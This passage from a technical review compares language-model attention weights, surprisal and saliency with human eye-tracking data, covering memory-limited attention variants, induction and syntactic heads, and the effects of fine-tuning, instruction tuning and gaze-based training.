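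Images may not have caused the improvement, because the vision-language models also trained on a lot of additional text. Qwen2-VL, for example, trained on about 1.4 trillion further tokens of text and images. How much the language model changed may also matter. Idefics2's attention weights stayed closest to those of its text-only parent, and it was the only vision-language model without an advantage.

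Attention sinks may have contributed to the advantage in the DeepSeek pair. The average weight on a sentence's first word fell from 0.79 to 0.15 between the two models, which left much more weight for other pairs of words. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the advantage also appeared when the researchers replaced the attention weights with features of the words' vectors. Information about look-backs is therefore also present in the vectors, not only in the attention heads.

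Some of every model's success may also come from simple patterns. Gao and colleagues found that fixed rules, such as each word pointing to the one before it, explain some eye movements between words. These look-backs also don't show whether attention follows a reader's goal, because the sentences came without a question, and relevance to a question mainly affects rereading.

### Memory limits and the fit of surprisal

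Apart from the comparisons with surprisal, the results above come directly from attention weights. Other researchers change how a model's attention works and then test how well its surprisal predicts reading times. Surprisal depends on everything the model computes, so a better fit to reading times does not mean that the attention weights have become more like human retrieval.

A standard decoder can draw on any earlier word in its context without the word fading from memory. *What Transformer Attention Mechanism Provides the Best Fit for Human Reading Times?* (2025) examines whether human-like limits improve predictions of reading times. The researchers trained small transformers with standard attention and with seven variants, then tested their surprisal against six reading datasets.

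Five variants restrict attention by distance. Two lower the scores of distant words, and the other three hide everything outside a window of two, three or five tokens. The remaining two variants depend on the content of the words in between, so they resemble interference. In forgetting-gate attention, each token determines how much the model's access to everything before it fades. Stick-breaking attention allocates attention from a fixed total of 1, starting with the nearest word. If the nearest word receives 0.6, 0.4 is left for the others, and if the next one back receives half of that, it gets 0.2.

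The two interference-based variants gave the best fit overall, although their ranking changed with the training data and the number of layers. An earlier finding that a penalty on distant words improves the fit held only under the original settings. In general, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better (a correlation of −0.69 between prediction error and fit). This may not hold for larger models, since the models tested had only two or four layers and were trained on at most two billion words.

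*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* compared transformers trained with and without a memory that fades. The models with fading memory learned language better, but their surprisal predicted reading times less well.

### Induction heads and syntactic heads

A language model's surprisal often matches reading times best fairly early in training and less well later, as Oh and Schuler (2023) found for the Pythia models. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) link this turning point to the sudden appearance of two kinds of specialised attention heads.

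An induction head helps a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. If an article mentions "Doctor Okafor" and later uses "Doctor" again, an induction head at the second "Doctor" puts its attention weight on "Okafor", the token that followed the first "Doctor". This raises the probability that the model predicts "Okafor" next. Aoyama and Wilcox detected such heads by giving the models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measuring how much weight each head put on the token to be copied.

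A syntactic head puts most of a word's attention weight on a grammatically related word. In "Alice saw the rabbit", for example, it might connect "rabbit" with "saw". Aoyama and Wilcox measured how often a head's strongest link matched a grammatical relation in the sentence.

The researchers trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed how early the heads appeared, and added three Pythia models. They then compared when the heads formed during training with when surprisal best fitted each set of reading data.

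| Reading data | Correlation with syntactic heads | Correlation with induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Provo | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Natural Stories | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MECO | −0.07 | 0.15 |

In three of the four collections, the best fit came at about the time the heads formed. Oh and Schuler had placed the turning point at about two billion training tokens, but some of the small models reached it much sooner. MECO, the fourth collection, did not follow this pattern. Aoyama and Wilcox mention known errors in that corpus but do not show that these caused the difference. Each correlation also covers only six models, so it can be very high even if the two events have no causal connection.

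To test for a cause, Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time and measured whether surprisal then predicted reading times better. In the smallest Pythia model, after two billion training tokens, switching off the heads that copied most tended to improve the fit to the Dundee data (a correlation of 0.7).

This result did not generalise. Across five models, five stages of training and four sets of reading data, more than half of the tests showed no significant relationship. The direction of the relationship also tended to differ between model families. Removing copying heads tended to improve the fit in the Pythia models, whereas removing syntactic heads tended to improve it in the small GPT-2 models. None of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the later decline cannot be traced to particular heads.

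Aoyama and Wilcox then tried to stop the heads from forming in the first place. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × (weight on grammatically related words)

A second version penalised copying instead. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. By the end of training, suppressing syntactic heads usually gave a better fit than ordinary training. Suppressing copying had mixed effects and worsened the fit to MECO at both values of λ tested. The penalties reduced the decline but often did not prevent it.

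This is better evidence of a cause than the timing alone, because the researchers changed the training and observed a different result. However, the penalties can affect much more than the heads they target. For example, models with the syntactic penalty were also worse at grammar, and Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that suppressing the heads may have limited memorisation.

Surprisal fits reading better without syntactic heads, while Yoshida and colleagues found that attention fits better when it operates on grammatical structure. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A model can become too good at predicting rare words to match human reading times, even if the spread of its attention still indicates where people have trouble retrieving an earlier word.

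### Rereading that surprisal does not explain

Surprisal also has a limit that better training may not remove. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 368 people reading sentences designed to be grammatically difficult. One example begins "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation". Readers first take "sent" as the main verb, but "deserves" shows that someone sent the file to the suspect. In the easier version, the words "who was" before "sent" prevent this misreading.

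Timkey and colleagues used 409 sets of surprisal values from transformers, recurrent networks and other language models. For each set, they estimated how surprisal relates to eye movements in ordinary sentences, then used that relationship to predict the extra difficulty at words like "deserves". The table shows averages over three types of misleading sentence.

| Extra difficulty in the misleading version | Readers, at "deserves" | Closest prediction | Readers, at the next word | Closest prediction |
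|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving on to the right | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in the rate of look-backs | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted most of the small delay when readers moved on without looking back. When they did look back, it underestimated the additional go-past time by a factor of 11 at the critical word and 20 at the next word.

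Higher surprisal could not plausibly close this gap. In the model whose surprisal was most strongly related to go-past time, each bit added at most about 12.4 milliseconds. That model's highest surprisal for any word in the difficult sentences was 25 bits, which corresponds to 310 milliseconds, far less than the 584 observed.

Timkey and colleagues compared the difficult words in misleading sentences with words of similar surprisal in ordinary ones. At 12 to 15 bits, go-past times involving a look-back averaged 1,840 milliseconds in misleading sentences and 802 in ordinary ones, so no single curve linking surprisal to reading time can fit both figures. Larger models predicted even smaller effects, and models with limited memory did no better.

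These findings and Staub and colleagues' results on agreement errors support E-Z Reader 10's assumption that fitting a word into its sentence affects eye movements only when the attempt fails.

Timkey and colleagues mention that readers may look back because memory retrieval fails, because two interpretations conflict, or because they lose the correct interpretation before they need it. They did not test attention weights, so it is still unknown whether the spread or shift of attention at a word like "deserves" would predict the rereading that surprisal does not.

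## What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's attention weights mainly in the later layers. The weights sometimes match human gaze slightly better afterwards, but pre-training has a far larger effect. Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning improves the match at all, partly because changes in the later layers barely affect the word scores that some methods produce.

### Which layers change

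Fine-tuning can adjust every layer, including the matrices that compute the first layer's queries and keys. In practice, attention changes mainly in the later layers, and the change depends on the task, according to Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) and Zhao and Bethard (2020), as cited by Brandl and colleagues.

*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* reports a similar division. The shallow layers were sensitive to features such as word length even in models with random parameters, but the deep layers became sensitive to question relevance only after fine-tuning.

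BERT's first layer also usually matches gaze best in ordinary reading. A comparison that relies mostly on this layer will show little effect of fine-tuning, even if the later layers have changed a lot.

### From random parameters to a fine-tuned model

Zou and colleagues compared random, pre-trained and fine-tuned models. The correlation between predicted and actual reading times was about 0.3 for random models and 0.5 for pre-trained ones. Fine-tuning raised the share of questions the models answered correctly from 37 to 73 per cent, but it raised the correlation only for local questions, not for global ones. Most of the match with readers was therefore present before fine-tuning.

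The benefit of fine-tuning also depended on who was reading and what they knew.

| Readers | Fine-tuned models compared with pre-trained ones |
|---|---|
| Non-native, one question type at a time | Better for local questions, no better for global ones |
| Non-native, question types mixed | Better |
| Native, question types mixed | Slightly better |
| Non-native, question shown only after reading | About the same |

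The last row is an important control. If fine-tuning simply made attention more human-like, it should have helped there too.

Fine-tuning brought no improvement for global questions, possibly because people with such a question lingered on the beginning of the passage. A pre-trained model already has information about word position, so the regression could capture much of this pattern without fine-tuning.

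Wu and colleagues compared the same three stages using gradient saliency. They tested four encoders and three decoders (the two GPT-2 models and OPT) on ZuCo's film reviews and relation search. The models did the same tasks as the readers, rating a film or identifying a relation. The table gives the mean Spearman correlations with reading time.

| Model | Reviews, random | Reviews, pre-trained | Reviews, fine-tuned | Relations, random | Relations, pre-trained | Relations, fine-tuned |
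|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| BERT large | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| DistilBERT | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 base | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| OPT | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

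Pre-training raised the correlation by 0.32 on average, and fine-tuning raised it by another 0.04. Fine-tuning increased the correlation in 12 of the 14 cases and reduced it in the other two. Wu and colleagues report that most of the gains were significant, but the standard errors are about 0.01, so the smallest differences may be noise. The decoders gained an average of 0.07 from fine-tuning, compared with 0.02 for the encoders.

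Part of the gain may come from training the output layer alone. A pre-trained model has no output layer trained for the task, so the score researchers use to compute its saliency is arbitrary. Fine-tuning makes the score meaningful, but it also changes the rest of the network. Training only the output layer would separate the two effects.

In BERT base, the saliency of an arbitrary score already has a correlation of 0.55 with gaze. This part of the match presumably reflects general differences between words that the network learned in pre-training, since it cannot come from learning to judge film reviews.

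Higher accuracy did not reliably go with a closer match between model saliency and human gaze. BERT large and RoBERTa classified the texts more accurately than BERT base, but their saliency usually matched gaze less well. Readers who answered more accurately were no closer to the models than other readers.

### Three word scores on the same sentences

Brandl and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and relations and found no significant change in how well its attention flow matched gaze. They used the same ZuCo sentences as Wu and colleagues, so the texts and readers cannot explain the different results. The table shows the correlations before and after fine-tuning, computed within each sentence and then averaged.

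| Word score | BERT base, reviews | BERT base, relations | BERT large, reviews | BERT large, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention flow from the last layer | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Mean weights of the last layer | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.14 → −0.06 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

Whether fine-tuning makes BERT more like a human reader depends on the measure used. Attention flow suggests no change, the last layer's mean attention weights suggest that BERT becomes less like a reader, and saliency suggests that it usually becomes slightly more like one.

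Fine-tuning changed BERT large's attention weights, even though Brandl and colleagues used very small training steps. On the film reviews, the learning rate was one millionth for BERT base and half that for BERT large. In BERT large, the last layer's match with gaze still fell from 0.28 to 0.17 on those reviews.

Attention flow misses such changes because a path can carry only as much as its weakest link. Suppose a path to a word has a link of 0.05 in the first layer and one of 0.3 in the last. If fine-tuning doubles the last link to 0.6, the path still carries 0.05. Flow from the first layer alone gave the same correlations before and after fine-tuning, as one would expect if the early layers hardly change.

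Zou and colleagues' method is much more sensitive to changes in the later layers. They used regression to predict reading times from the 144 heads, fitting it separately for each version of a model. If fine-tuning makes a few heads in these layers respond to relevant words, the regression can give those heads more influence, even if the average over all heads matches gaze less well. Zou and colleagues report the correlation for the simple average only for the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning improves the match without this fitting.

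They also used only the weights from the CLS token. CLS is one of many attending tokens in a 20-token sentence, so even a large change in its weights would have little effect on an average over all of them. Repeating the comparison on ZuCo with CLS weights alone would show how much this matters.

Text length could also play a part. In a passage of several hundred words, a model can shift its attention from one line to another, whereas people reading a single sentence have to take in most of it anyway. But Wu and colleagues found gains with single sentences, so an effect is possible even with short texts.

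### Reading the same sentence with and without a goal

If fine-tuning adapts a model to a task, its attention should become more like the gaze of people doing that task, but not necessarily more like that of people reading normally. ZuCo allows a small test because 48 of its sentences appear in both the normal reading task and the relation search. Brandl and colleagues compared BERT with both sets of gaze data.

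| BERT's word score | Normal reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| Attention flow, pre-trained | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Attention flow, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Mean weights of the last layer, pre-trained | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Mean weights of the last layer, fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In the last layer, fine-tuning improved the match with the relation search by 0.11 and with normal reading by only 0.03. The task optimisation account predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Fine-tuning did not improve the same score across all the sentences in the relation search, so the gain may be due to chance in this small sample.

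Attention flow matched people's gaze during normal reading better than their gaze during the search, both before and after fine-tuning. The sentences were identical, so the difference must come from how people read them. This supports the view that BERT's early attention resembles reading without a particular goal. The readers' gaze in the two tasks correlated at 0.72, so pre-trained BERT matched their normal reading almost as well as their gaze during the search did.

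Wu and colleagues did not compare saliency with normal reading, which they list as future work. Without that comparison, their gains could mean that fine-tuned models are closer to people doing the same task, or just closer to readers in general.

### Instruction tuning and model size

Developers of chatbots use a broader kind of fine-tuning called instruction tuning, which trains a model on many different requests paired with suitable responses. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instruction tuning makes decoders more like human readers. The study, the published follow-up to the group's 2023 comparison of model sizes, used the eye movements of 51 native English speakers.

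The base models were four sizes of LLaMA and four of GPT-2. Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with responses, and Vicuna is LLaMA fine-tuned on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers again scored each layer by how well all its heads together predicted look-backs, relative to the readers' average. The table shows the score of each model's best layer, from the paper's supplement.

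| Parameters | LLaMA (base) | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| 13 billion | 0.364 | 0.374 | 0.361 |
| 30 billion | 0.387 | | |
| 65 billion | 0.406 | | |

Instruction tuning changed the score by at most 0.01, and none of these differences was significant. Going from the smallest LLaMA to the largest raised it by 0.06. The scores are lower than in the 2023 study, probably because this time the researchers removed fixed patterns, such as attention to the previous word, before making the predictions. They also penalised large coefficients.

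In the 2024 preprint *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models' alignment*, the researchers controlled for the larger number of heads in bigger models by building a copy of each model with random parameters and subtracting the copy's score from the original's. According to the published version, these control models did not differ significantly from one another.

Model size does not fully explain the differences in score. The four GPT-2 models range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but all scored between 0.17 and 0.19, with no upward trend. The large gap between GPT-2 and LLaMA may have more to do with training data, since LLaMA was trained on more than 100 times as much text.

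Better next-word prediction does not explain how closely a model's attention matches readers' look-backs. Instruction tuning made the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA worse at prediction, raising its average error from 4.88 to 5.26 in Vicuna's case. GPT-2 Large has almost the same error as Vicuna, but Vicuna's attention matched look-backs about twice as well. The largest LLaMA had an error of 4.81, only slightly better than the smallest.

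Gao and colleagues measured how far each instruction-tuned model's attention weights diverged from those of its base model. For most pairs, the divergence was small in every layer. The exception was the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, whose weights differed more from LLaMA's, particularly in the higher layers. Its match with look-backs was still practically the same (0.361 compared with 0.364), so attention can change without becoming more or less like human reading.

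Putting an instruction before a sentence changed the attention weights within that sentence more in the tuned models than in the base models. The researchers used two instructions, "Please translate this sentence into German:" and "Please paraphrase this sentence:". Five random words in front of the sentence did not produce such a difference.

The readers in this study had no comparable instruction, since they read each article normally and then answered ten questions about it. Gao and colleagues checked whether people read in a more goal-directed way as the experiment went on, which might have favoured the tuned models in later articles, but found no such trend. Their result is therefore consistent with Zou and colleagues' control experiment, in which fine-tuning gave no advantage when readers did not know the question.

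Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked suitable recordings of people following instructions. They instead compared the models' surprisal, rather than their attention, with the brain activity of 26 people answering questions about an audiobook. The base model matched the brain activity better at 8 billion parameters, but the tuned model did at 70 billion, so the results do not show whether tuning improves the match.

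Other work on surprisal is consistent with the eye-movement results. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, in which instruction-tuned models were generally no better than base models at simulating human reading. The Falcon models showed a moderate benefit, but they had been tuned with a different method, so the type of tuning may matter.

### Judging chatbot answers

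*OASST-ETC Dataset* matches the readers' task more closely to the models' training. The researchers recorded 24 people reading pairs of answers to 360 prompts. Participants read a prompt, read and rated both answers, and then chose the better one. Developers collect similar judgements to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its further training.

The study compared gaze with attention in encoders, base decoders, instruction-tuned decoders and reward models. The base version of Llama 3.1 generally matched gaze better than both its instruction-tuned version and a reward model built on it, so training for the readers' task of judging answers did not appear to make attention more human-like. Encoders matched gaze better still, although they were not trained for that task.

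The match was best in the first layer for encoders and in the middle and upper layers for most decoders. Base and tuned versions of the same model had similar patterns across layers. Mouratidi and Poesio had found the best match for Llama 3.1 in its second layer, so it remains uncertain which decoder layers match best. The two studies may also have used different quantities, because *OASST-ETC Dataset* refers to values from before the softmax, which would be attention scores instead of weights.

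In the main comparison, the reward models received the answer without the prompt, which put them at a disadvantage because they need the question to judge the answer sensibly. When the researchers added the prompt, the reward models' attention matched the readers' gaze better. They take this as a sign that the models now had the same context as the readers.

A simpler possible explanation is that any text of the same length as the prompt might improve the match. With a prompt in front, the attention sink falls in the prompt, and the answer's first words lose much of the advantage that early words have in a decoder. An unrelated prompt would test this explanation, much as the random words did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

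The gaze data are also noisier than in the other studies. At most three people read each answer, compared with 25 per passage in Zou and colleagues' main experiment, and the eye tracker took 60 measurements per second instead of 500. This makes small differences between models hard to detect, so the results are evidence against a large benefit from tuning but cannot rule out a small one.

### Training attention on gaze

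Researchers have also turned the comparison around and used gaze data to train models. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = task error + λ × (difference between attention shares and gaze shares)

The number λ sets how much the match with gaze counts. Another method uses gaze as a mask that limits which words the model can attend to. Zhang and Hollenstein applied masks based on eye-tracking features to question answering in 2024.

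Brandl and colleagues report that earlier studies that used gaze in training achieved similar or better performance at labelling parts of speech, shortening sentences, detecting sentiment and answering questions about a text. In 2020, Sood and colleagues trained a model on language and gaze together. It performed competitively at paraphrasing and shortening sentences, and its attention became more specific to the task. *OASST-ETC Dataset* reports a 2024 finding by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues that eye-tracking signals can make reward models more accurate.

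Better performance does not show that the models benefited from anything specific to human attention. Gaze depends heavily on word length and frequency, so a penalty based on those two properties might help just as much. The gaze penalty could also help simply by keeping the model from overfitting a small training set. Training with reading times shuffled among words of similar length and frequency would help separate these explanations.

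A closer match with gaze is unsurprising when fine-tuning penalizes attention heads for departing from it. Testing the match on new readers and new texts, and in heads that the penalty did not cover, would be more informative. A model could satisfy the penalty in some heads while using others to do the task.

Most of these studies used gaze data from people who were reading freely rather than doing the task the model was learning. This may limit the benefit, because the words people look at longest in normal reading are not always the ones needed to find the answer.

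Eye-tracking data are expensive to collect and unavailable for new texts, so many applications use reading times predicted by a second model instead. *OASST-ETC Dataset* reports that people spent longer per word on the answers labelled as worse, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, while a RoBERTa model trained on gaze from ZuCo and Provo predicted a difference of only 0.12. For answers that all three assigned participants had read, the real difference was 0.26, and the predicted difference was 0.09 and not significant. The model had learned from other kinds of reading, so its predictions missed much of what was specific to judging an answer.

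Brandl and colleagues suggest training models so that their attention flow, instead of their raw attention weights, matches human gaze. But flow largely reflects the first layer, so a model could improve on this measure by attending even more to long and rare words, without getting better at finding what a reader with a question would look for.
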